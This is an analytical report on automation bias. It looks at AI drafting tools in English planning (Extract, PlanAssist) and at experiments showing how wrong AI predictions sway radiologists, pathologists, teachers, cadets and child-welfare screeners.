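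If Extract shifted the outline of a square field 200 metres wide by 20 metres to one side, the overlap with the correct outline would be 82%, and the draft would still pass. But the digital map would omit a 20-metre strip along one edge, wide enough for a house, where the direction applied. An owner there could check the map and conclude that they didn't need permission. On the opposite edge, a neighbour might apply for permission that the law didn't require.

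The evaluators could see the displacement because they had laid the draft over the council's existing digital outline. A user who is digitising a document for the first time has only the scan and the draft, which show the same shape around the same farm. The error probably arose when the software placed the map, before it traced anything. If so, comparing the two shapes won't reveal it. The user has to pick a landmark on the scan, such as a hedge or the corner of a barn, and check that the line meets it in the same place on the modern map. Farmland may not have a suitable landmark, and this shortage makes Extract less accurate there as well as making its drafts harder to check.

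An officer tracing the boundary by hand could also misplace it, but she would have to decide where each corner went and would probably notice when she was unsure. The AI draft shows a sharp line everywhere, even where there is little evidence for its position.

Later users will see the boundary line without the scanned map. *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) describes Extract as the foundation for a second tool, which assesses planning applications. If that tool treats a misplaced boundary as correct, the officer who reviews its assessment will be two steps away from the original map.

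### PlanAssist and the recommendation on the screen

The second tool is PlanAssist, which the government first called Augmented Planning Decisions. Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British AI company Faculty are developing it for householder applications, such as extensions and loft conversions, which account for nearly 70% of planning applications in England. The government's June 2026 press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, describes the output as "an initial assessment" that officers can consider when they make their decision.

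According to a June description by Larter and Thacker, who work at Google DeepMind, the prototype shows the officer the site information on one screen, picks out the relevant policies and gives citations for her to verify. It also summarises the letters from neighbours and drafts the final report, with reasons and proposed conditions. Faculty's account from the same month, *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system* (Maltby and Leow, 2026), adds that she can click into each part of the analysis to see the information behind it. The tool then recommends that she accept the application, accept it with conditions or decline it, and she can amend or overrule anything.

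All of this is ready before she makes up her mind. None of these descriptions mentions an independent-first review. The prototype logs every step of its work, so a council could presumably count how often officers agree with it. But as with the conservation officer's 45, the log would not show what officers would have decided without the prototype.

Correcting this draft is harder than correcting an outline, because much of it is judgement. An officer can't check an original document to find out whether an extension would make a neighbour's garden feel closed in, or spoil a row of matching rear elevations in a conservation area. Disagreeing with the recommendation also takes more work than agreeing, because the officer has to replace the draft's reasoning with her own instead of signing a report that is nearly ready.

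She also depends on the tool for part of the evidence. Suppose a neighbour writes a rambling letter that mentions, near the end, that the extension would destroy the last original wash-house in the terrace. If the summary leaves this out, the recommendation can be wrong even if every policy citation is correct. Urbanist Architecture's *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), a guide from an architecture firm, warns that a summary may favour polished wording over a valid point badly put. It advises officers to check for omissions as closely as they check the conclusions. To do that, they would have to read the letters, which is some of the work the tool is supposed to save.

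Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils have tested the tool since May 2026. They volunteered, and the ministry chose them for their different planning environments (MHCLG Digital, *Using AI to support planning decisions*, 2026). In October, Larter and Thacker reported a reduction of up to 58% in householder assessment times in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (2026). As Urbanist Architecture points out, this figure measures the time officers spend on assessment tasks. An application can still spend weeks in consultation or waiting for revised drawings, so the eight-week wait will not shrink by the same proportion.

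The 58% figure also combines different kinds of saved time. Some of that time must have gone on retyping addresses and hunting for PDFs, and losing that work does no harm. But officers also learn about a case while they search through policies and old files, and this is when they would find something that contradicts the recommendation. If they saved time by looking at less evidence, they also raised the risk of automation bias.

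It is also unclear how closely the tests resembled ordinary work. Osley (2026), in *AI planning tool had ‘personality’ bent on rejecting applications*, reports that Camden said, in reply to a freedom of information request, that its officers had not used the tool on any live application. The council had instead supplied about 100 householder applications that it had recently decided. A mistake on a closed case can't harm anybody, so an officer may review the draft more casually than usual, or she may be more careful because she knows she is taking part in a test.

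Neither the government nor the developers appear to have published any measure of how often officers follow a wrong recommendation. Camden's hundred cases could help provide one, because officers presumably decided them without seeing a recommendation, so their decisions could serve as a reference. Despite the promise that a qualified officer will review every assessment, no one will know how often that review catches wrong recommendations until someone measures it.

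The government is nevertheless expanding the trial to 15 councils. The 12 new councils are joining in three groups for a 12-month phase that uses live applications. The government intends to offer the tool to every council in England by the end of 2027, subject to further testing, and councils will be free to decline it.

The London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the capital's mayor, has opened an inquiry called *How is AI being used in planning in London?* The most relevant testimony so far came in October from Mike Kiely, who chairs the Planning Officers Society. As Osley reports, Kiely had advised an unnamed Californian company that was bidding for the government contract, and had seen its system process three or four applications. He told the committee that the system had a "personality", in that it looked for a problem and, once it had found one, treated that as grounds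 for refusal. When he raised this with the firm, it replied that the system would learn.

Kiely did not suggest that this software was PlanAssist. A handful of applications is a small sample, but his account shows how he spotted the tendency. As a team leader, he had been able to tell which officer wrote a report, and he read the software's reports the same way, as the work of one author. An officer reviewing a single application would have seen a refusal with a plausible reason, much as a reviewer in Sweden would see a reasonable-looking 30 for one wooden house.

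The hearing also covered the letters that such tools summarise. Residents can now use AI to write their objections. Kiely had tried this with two chatbots, and both produced four or five pages that sounded good but were, in his words, "complete rubbish". As such letters become longer and more numerous, officers will need the summaries more and be less likely to read the originals and notice what the summaries missed. In late November the committee announced that it would continue its investigation.

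### Why Te Papa stopped

Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, tried a similar division of labour on its own archive and decided against it. The archive goes back to 1865 and has 32,000 records to appraise. Appraisal means assigning each record to a class in a legal schedule, and the class determines whether the museum keeps it, destroys it or transfers it to the national archives.

In *Can AI appraise Te Papa’s public records?*, Watkins and Twist describe first trying to match words in the records with words in the schedules. This failed because the two shared little vocabulary, and because a word such as "donation" could mean a gift of money in one and a new object for the collection in the other. They then gave the schedules to an OpenAI model and asked it to return a class for each record, with a confidence level and its reasoning. In early runs, it confidently returned classes that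 did not exist.

They improved the results with clearer instructions, hints from a keyword scan and limits on the data given to the model. They also added a check that looked up each class in the schedules and sent the record back if the class was missing. The success rate in their tests rose to around 75%. The model appraised 1,000 records in three and a half hours for about 12 New Zealand dollars, so the whole archive would have taken less than five days and cost under 400 dollars.

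At that success rate, about 8,000 of the 32,000 records would have had the wrong class. The automatic check would have removed invented classes, which are the easiest errors for an archivist to catch because she only has to look them up. The remaining errors would all have been real classes, each with a stated reason, and she wouldn't have known which 8,000 records had them.

Watkins and Twist stopped because they thought the model did not understand the consequences of its choices, not because of its error rate. Classifying a record as research would keep it at Te Papa, while classifying it under the history and social development of the agency would send it to the national archives. The same record might fit either class, but the choice affects who can use it and the museum's relationships with researchers and other institutions. They concluded that they could not safely leave this choice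 to the model.

The paper does not describe a trial in which archivists corrected the model's drafts, so it is unknown how many of the wrong classes staff would have caught. To correct the drafts properly, an archivist would have had to think through the consequences of each class for each record, and so would have done most of the appraisal herself.

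## How a wrong prediction changes an expert's judgement

Te Papa never found out how many wrong classes its archivists would have let through, and the English evaluators did not report how many errors remained in corrected records. For more than twenty years, medical researchers have tested how wrong predictions affect experts' judgement. Many of these tests involve professionals who read mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. A biopsy or a later scan usually shows whether a patient had cancer, so the researchers know which predictions were wrong.

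A wrong prediction can affect an expert's judgement in three ways. It can direct her attention, so that she searches less closely where the software has marked nothing. She can treat it like a colleague's opinion and defer to it. If it is a number, it can pull her own estimate towards it. Most of the experiments below involve more than one of these effects, but each gives clearer evidence about one of them.

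### Cancers without a mark

Breast screening used computer-aided detection (CAD) software long before today's AI. The software marks areas of a mammogram that might be abnormal, and the reader decides what they are. One widely studied tool, ImageChecker, found around 90% of cancers in early evaluations but placed about two marks per case, most of them on healthy tissue.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied what readers do when a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool misses a cancer. They gave 20 British readers 60 cases with the tool's marks. Thirty of the cases were cancers, chosen so that the tool failed on 20 of them. It marked only the wrong area on 11 and marked nothing on nine. The correct decision on a cancer was to recall the patient for more tests. The readers did so badly that the researchers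 then asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD, to see whether the cases were just hard.

| Correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the tool marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no mark | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with no mark | 94% | 88% |

The cases were hard. Six senior readers reviewed the 30 cancers again, knowing where each one was, and the researchers used their answers to classify six of the cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. When those six cancers were excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 54% without it.

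The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The CAD group also did worse on cancers that the tool had marked correctly and recalled fewer healthy patients, so these readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance explains the nine-point gap in the top row, CAD accounts for about 16 points of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers.

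Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for omission errors, in which a reader misses something that the tool failed to mark. The reader may stop searching too early because she sees no marks. Or she may find something ambiguous, notice that the tool has not marked it, and decide that it is harmless. She is then using the tool to diagnose, which its makers did not design it to do.

Either habit could have been sensible. All 20 readers had used the tool in an earlier trial, where between 8% and 25% of the unmarked cases in each set were cancers. In the new set the share was 33%, but nobody had told the readers, so they were relying on experience that no longer applied.

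That earlier trial, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without CAD, had found no average effect. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed its data and found two effects that had cancelled out. With CAD, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones.

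The second figure needs some caution because it amounts to about 13 decisions, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. People who do exceptionally well in one session also tend to do worse in the next, with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this did not significantly affect their result, but testing a new group of readers would be a better check. Their general point, that an average effect of zero can hide both help and harm, does not depend on the exact figure.

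In a population-scale study of routine screening by Fenton and colleagues, accuracy was also lower with CAD (0.871) than without it (0.919), on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) cite the study in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*.

### What the eyes do

Researchers can use eye-tracking cameras to check whether readers search less. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme judge 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Fourteen of the cases were cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader recalled 71% of these for further tests without the AI and 39% with it. Readers' eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these images, 0.44 with the AI compared with 0.47 without it.

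The eye-tracking data probably explain only part of the mechanism, although the radiologist Filippo Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that they explained it. The rate of fixations fell by about 6%, while the share of these cancers that readers caught fell by nearly half. A small reduction could matter a lot if readers skipped the glance at the tumour. But the figures fit the other explanation from the CAD study at least as well, in which readers see something and dismiss it because the software has not marked it.

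Readers also spent less time on images with fewer marks. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the same experiment, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Some of the unmarked cases may have been easier, so the AI may not have caused the whole difference.

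When the AI wrongly flagged healthy patients, the readers correctly cleared 39% of them with the AI and 21% without it. Automation bias would be expected to lower this share. The rise may be due to the score from 0 to 100 that the tool displayed with each mark. On one normal mammogram, it placed two marks with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm on this mammogram when unaided, but only two did so with the AI. Although the marks were formally warnings, a score of 35 may have reassured readers who had been more worried than that.

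Narrowing a search can also improve it. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, and that they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the AI has marked the right places, but when it has missed a cancer, radiologists pay less attention to the part of the image that contains it.

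### Advice with a reputation

An expert may examine all the evidence and still defer to a prediction, as she might to a colleague she respects. Gaube and colleagues tested whether it matters if advice appears to come from an AI. As Roy and colleagues describe the experiment, people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Clinicians were less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no difference.

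If clinicians treat software much as they treat a colleague, its track record should affect how much they trust it. In the best-known experiment on radiologists, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the software began with a perfect record. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

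Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists graded 81.3% and 24.8% correctly, and very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%.

Only part of the 37-point fall among the very experienced radiologists is harm from wrong advice, because the fall is measured against cases where they saw a right suggestion, not cases they judged unaided. If they would have scored 65% unaided (an invented figure), the right suggestions raised their accuracy by 17 points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 20.

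The radiologists also had good reason to trust the system, because its first ten answers were all correct. It was right on 70% of the 40 later cases, and a system with that accuracy would start with ten correct answers only about 3% of the time, so the start made it look better than it was. The experiment shows how far experts will follow advice from a system that appears more accurate than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the figures describe a response to supposed AI advice and cannot be generalised directly to a tool in everyday use.

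A suggested grade can act as an anchor that shifts a radiologist's own estimate, as well as an opinion she may defer to, and this design cannot separate the two effects. For example, a radiologist who would have chosen a low grade might see a high suggestion and settle on a grade in between. Her grade would be wrong even though she had not deferred to the system.

### A pull on the estimate

The officer in the opening example, who saw a 60 and entered 45, had neither missed anything nor deferred to the prediction. The closest professional equivalent is the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which pathology experts also looked at an image and gave a number from 0 to 100. The experts made their unaided and assisted estimates two weeks apart. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

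Across all 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave the AI almost as much weight as their own earlier answer:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate + a constant

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and the AI predicts 40%. If we leave out the constant, her final estimate is about 29%. The study's 25% threshold is the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. If the true figure is 15%, her estimate has moved to the wrong side of the threshold, although she never accepted the AI's 40%. A laboratory might then run the test on a sample with too little tumour DNA and report no mutation when there is one.

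The experts changed sides to agree with the AI in 67 of the 560 estimates. They went from wrong to right in 29 and from right to wrong in 38, which gives the 7% rate. The AI still improved the estimates on average. Without a time limit, their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7.

The experts seem to have told good advice from bad to some extent. They gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and a weight of 0.30, still well above zero, when it was further away.

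All of these figures probably overstate the AI's influence somewhat, because the experts never repeated the task without it. People who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, so some of the 38 reversals would have happened anyway. A second look also tends to move a bad first estimate towards the truth. If the AI's prediction is closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, this correction usually moves the expert towards the AI as well, so it looks like reliance on the AI.

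Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found a similar effect among general practitioners, who gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of about 0.54 when assessing cancer risk.

### Ten seconds an image

Rosbach and colleagues also put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The pathologists gave in to the AI no more often when hurried, making 19 harmful switches in 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it.

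However, the final estimates in the harmful switches were less accurate with the countdown, missing the truth by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. The researchers link this to heavier reliance on the AI. Under time pressure, the weight experts gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight they gave their own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

The change in weight is better supported than the difference in error size, because it draws on all 560 estimates and a separate test on the experts' average reliance supports it. The difference in error size is based on only 19 cases in each condition, and the errors varied so much that a gap of eight points could easily be chance. The researchers acknowledge that a countdown on each image is unlike a normal working day. Pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of samples still waiting, and an officer with sixty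 records to clear would too.

### Why the rates differ so much

Very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were wrong on 55% of the cases with wrong advice, while the pathologists' rate was 7%. Most of that gap comes from how the researchers designed the studies and counted the errors.

A third experiment can show how the error rate depends on the denominator. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists grade 200 mammograms with AI advice, after secretly shifting 30% of the AI's grades by one step. The radiologists saw the advice before grading in half of these altered cases and after giving their own grade in the other half. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that they agreed with the AI's wrong grade in 65 of 180 altered cases (36.1%) when they saw the advice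 first, and in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they graded first.

Together these make 126 errors in 360 altered cases, or 35%. The six radiologists made 1,200 assisted judgements in all, so these errors were 10.5% of the total. The next table applies the same conversion to the other studies.

| Study | What counts as an error | Share of cases with wrong advice | Share of all cases with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
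| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | Any wrong grade | 80% | 24% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | Any wrong grade | 55% | 16% |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Following the altered grade | 35% | 10.5% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Switching from right to wrong | 23–45% (assumed) | 7% |

The range in the bottom row depends on how many images the AI placed on the wrong side of the 25% threshold, which the researchers do not report. All 28 experts saw every image, so each such image adds 28 cases to the denominator. The 38 harmful switches would be 45% of the cases with wrong advice if there were three such images, and 23% if there were six.

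The right-hand column still runs from 7% to 24%, partly because the studies count different things. Dratsch and colleagues count every wrong grade, including those the radiologists would have given without the AI. Rosbach and colleagues count an error only if the expert had been right on her own and then crossed the threshold. They would not count an expert who went from 60% to 80% when the truth was 55%, however strongly the AI had influenced her.

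The two groups also had different evidence about how reliable the advice was. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas the pathologists were using a real model whose errors were sometimes obvious.

Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% falls within the 6–11% reported in earlier medical studies, and take this as a sign that the bias is similar across settings. The agreement is weak evidence, because a rate with this denominator also depends on how often the software is wrong.

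### Experts who use the advice too little

Radiologists can also give AI predictions too little weight, as Agarwal and colleagues found in an experiment. This can harm patients when a radiologist dismisses a correct warning.

This finding is compatible with the harm in the other experiments. Suppose an AI's record justifies a weight of 0.6, but a radiologist gives it only 0.3. When the AI's estimate is 30 points higher than her own correct one, she still moves nine points in the wrong direction. Trusting the AI even less would reduce her error on that case but increase it on the many cases where the AI is right.

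Most of the experiments above cannot show whether experts rely on AI too much overall, because the researchers included so many AI errors. The advice was wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the study by Dratsch and colleagues and in 28 of 60 in the study by Taib and colleagues, and CAD failed on two thirds of the cancers in the study by Alberdi and colleagues. A tool in daily use should be wrong far less often, so it would do less harm in total, but experts might be more likely to miss each error. Romeo and Conti note that people often fail to check a system critically once they believe it is highly reliable.

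Rosbach and colleagues describe their pathologists as reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them, whether or not it was right. The count of 67 switches in 560 estimates is not enough to show this, because the expert and the AI may already have been on the same side of the threshold in many of the remaining cases.

Double reading, in which a second person reviews each mammogram after the first, provides better evidence that experts can resist a wrong prediction. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who read mammograms after an AI with those who read them after a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

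This seems to contradict Gaube's finding that the source of advice makes no difference, but Gaube changed only the stated source of the advice, while the double-reading study used a real AI that made its own kinds of error. The AI found as many cancers as the human first readers but raised more false alarms, which may be easier to overrule than missed cancers. The readers' readiness to correct the AI did not make up for the extra false alarms. Final accuracy was 80.8% with the AI as first reader and 85.0% with a human.

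Some experts hardly react to wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, very experienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, and in the same number when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. The study had only nine readers, and less experienced ones did change their ratings.

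AI can also help where expertise is short. Pesapane mentions a July 2026 study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. A municipality without a heritage officer might see a similar benefit if the software works well on local buildings.

### When nobody learns the right answer

None of these experiments involved heritage reviewers, so the percentages are not estimates for a conservation department. The three routes are more likely to carry over, because they depend on how people search images and weigh advice, and a heritage officer does both. However, she has no equivalent of a biopsy to show whether her judgement was right.

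The mammogram readers had learned from experience that an unmarked case was usually healthy, and in the earlier trial this was true. An officer whose software marks buildings that deserve a site visit may likewise come to believe that unmarked buildings are rarely worth visiting. But she has not visited most of them, so her belief rests on not having heard of any that were missed. A missed cancer often shows up later as illness, whereas the department may never hear of a medieval frame that stays hidden behind render or that a builder removes during a renovation.

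The pathology experiment is the closest match for a heritage indicator score, since the pathologists also estimated a number from an image and experts often disagree about the answer. A weight of about 0.4 or 0.5 on the prediction is therefore a reasonable first guess for heritage officers, and the hypothetical officer who moved halfway from 30 to 60 would be typical. The guess could be too low. Romeo and Conti report that undue trust grows as an automated output becomes harder to verify, and a heritage officer may have no check equivalent to a pathologist counting the cells.

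The lack of a known answer matters most for the software's reputation. The radiologists in Dratsch's study trusted the system after ten correct suggestions. An officer cannot tell whether ten heritage scores are correct, only whether they seem reasonable to her. If she saw each score before she judged the building, it will have pulled her own view towards it. She may then remember ten agreements and trust the eleventh score more, although the software produced part of that agreement.

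An expert could not tell from her own confidence that a wrong prediction had misled her. The pathology experts were more confident with the AI than without it (3.64 against 3.30 on a five-point scale), and they relied on it more when they felt surer of their assisted answer.

Even in a field with clear answers, experts can fail to notice that a tool has got worse if nobody gives them the answers at the time. After the CAD experiment, Alberdi and colleagues asked the readers how the new cases compared with those in the earlier trial. Only ten of the 20 replied. Four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, when it had missed about twice as many. Five found its marks more useful than before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

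## When reviewers follow a wrong prediction and when they resist it

The readers who failed to notice that their CAD tool had got worse were specialists doing familiar work. So were the second readers who overruled wrong AI opinions more often than wrong human ones. Expertise alone doesn't determine whether reviewers follow a wrong prediction. Their response also seems to depend on how much work it takes to disagree, what they think of AI, how they learned the job and what other evidence they have.

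### The work of disagreeing

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the annotation experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. The participants, recruited in the United States through an online work platform, each saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's emissions for 2020, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves so that they could control the errors.

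A random half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one of the AI's figures as wrong. This group accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66% in the other group. A regression that adjusted for personal characteristics found no difference in accuracy.

The extra typing made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The harm depends on which kind of error is worse. An officer who wrongly rejects a good label wastes a few minutes, but if she accepts a wrong "no heritage value", the owner may replace the windows before anyone looks again. The effect in the experiment was weak, but it may be stronger with Extract, because redrawing one of its boundaries is much more work than typing a number.

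The kind of error made a much bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit, about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category in the table, and 31% of those where seeing the error required understanding the accounting rules. These percentages come from very few tables, and no group judged the tables without the AI's answers. The 31% may therefore mean only that some tables were hard to judge, with or without the AI's answers.

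A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. It also made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. This casts some doubt on the idea that the radiologists in Dratsch's study followed bad advice because the first ten suggestions had been good. Dratsch's study could not test that idea, because it had no comparison group in which the software started badly. But the participants had only three tables from which to judge the AI, compared with the radiologists' ten mammograms, and any who overlooked the early errors would not have known that the AI had started badly.

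### What the reviewer thinks of AI

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those with less favourable views caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

Beck and colleagues could randomise the typing but not the attitudes, so some other trait may explain the sceptics' results. The mix of cases also favoured the sceptics. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, and the AI was wrong on four of them. A participant who rejected every figure without reading it would have been right 57% of the time, but would be right only 10% of the time with a tool that is 90% accurate. The sceptics did reject more correct figures than the others, and with an accurate tool those rejections would lower their scores more. A heritage department that chose its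 most sceptical officers as reviewers might catch more errors and still end up with worse records.

### Cadets and the public

Training might help people resist wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample came from the 9,000 adults surveyed in 2022 for the experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). To match the cadets, the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

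Cadets and members of the public had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer, as in an independent-first review. In the easier rounds, where they could check the shapes against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

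Those are shares of all trials, including the ones with right advice. On trials with wrong advice, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. These figures probably overstate the groups' algorithm aversion, because the researchers counted participants as following the advice only if they switched to it. Five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in about 44% of them, would give 519 trials, and the paper counts 516. So the count seems to include trials where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who identified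 the aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer would then be counted as rejecting right advice.

The same counting problem does not explain why the cadets did better than the public when the advice was wrong. The cadets were right 77% of the time in the practice rounds, so they probably had more correct first answers to abandon in the main rounds, yet they abandoned fewer. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two options. People who can hardly do a task have good reason to take advice on it, but the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

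Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. The cadets also knew more about AI, had volunteered through a course and took the test three years after the public did. The study did find one habit that a department could try to teach, which is to consider how thoroughly a source has been tested before relying on it. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the source was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public's figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The description could not help the cadets here, because the researchers had decided at random whether each recommendation was right, but it would help with a real tool and honest test results.

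### Experts at their own kind of work

Few of these participants had ever identified aircraft for a living, and the online workers had no stake in the emissions tables. Professionals might take more care over their own cases. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) used this idea in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* to explain why nine of the studies they compared found automation bias with AI that gives reasons for its advice, while four did not.

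All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Most of the studies that did find it tested online workers on questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend, or people with medical knowledge on tasks outside their job, such as labelling articles by topic. Three tested experts on realistic tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias may come from participants who had no reason to check the advice properly.

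This comparison covers a few studies that also differed in other ways, and the survey's breakdown of the nine positive studies adds up to ten. The mammography experiments also challenge its conclusion, because wrong advice misled even very experienced radiologists at familiar work. The radiologists had no patient waiting for the result, so motivation could still be part of the explanation.

Teachers are useful to study because marking is routine for them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told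 that the suggested mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

| | Labelled as a colleague's mark | Labelled as an AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion too harsh | 1.4 points from the fair mark | 1.6 points |
| Suggestion too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

A teacher who left the suggested 5 unchanged would have been three points off the fair mark. The teachers' average error was about half that or more, even though they had the list in front of them. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so some of this error may come from the teachers' own marking habits. The AI label made a reliable difference only when the suggestion was harsh, adding 0.3 points (22%) to the error after adjustment.

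The extra deference appeared among humanities teachers and teachers who felt confident with technology, but not clearly among science teachers or the less confident. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these subgroup differences because the uncertainty ranges overlap in some comparisons. Still, the result for confident teachers fits the finding that people who thought well of AI let more errors through. The researchers suggest that humanities teachers may defer more because their marking usually leaves more room for judgement, and heritage assessment leaves at least as much room.

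### Officials with a case file

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what officials do with wrong scores in real cases. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. The software labelled the highest-scoring cases mandatory investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close them. The county later discovered that the system had miscalculated some inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

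De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. The workers clearly used the tool. They had investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved the mandatory label before it arrived, and investigated 71% of such cases afterwards. But they did not follow it blindly:

- Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest.
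- Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.
- They investigated 66% of all cases that carried the label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

The workers were therefore good at avoiding omission errors, where a low score might have led them to dismiss a serious case. They were less good at avoiding commission errors, and outside the top of the scale they showed no comparable tendency to discount scores that were too high. The 57% does not measure automation bias alone, because workers investigated about 45% of all cases and would have looked into some of the mislabelled ones anyway.

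De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the errors against the score the tool should have shown, which is itself only a prediction. But later decisions support the workers' judgment. In the same 11-to-15 band, social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and to 15% of the others.

The workers had heard the call and could open the public records that the tool had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both the information and the experience helped, but they could not vary either in a study of past cases. A radiology experiment gives some support to the role of information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), contextual information improved radiologists' performance on average, while AI predictions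 did not.

The county's workers also overruled the mandatory label in about a third of cases, even though they needed approval to do so. They had much more at stake than the online workers who were reluctant to type a number. Even so, the increase from 58% to 71% could reflect the need for approval as well as trust in the score.

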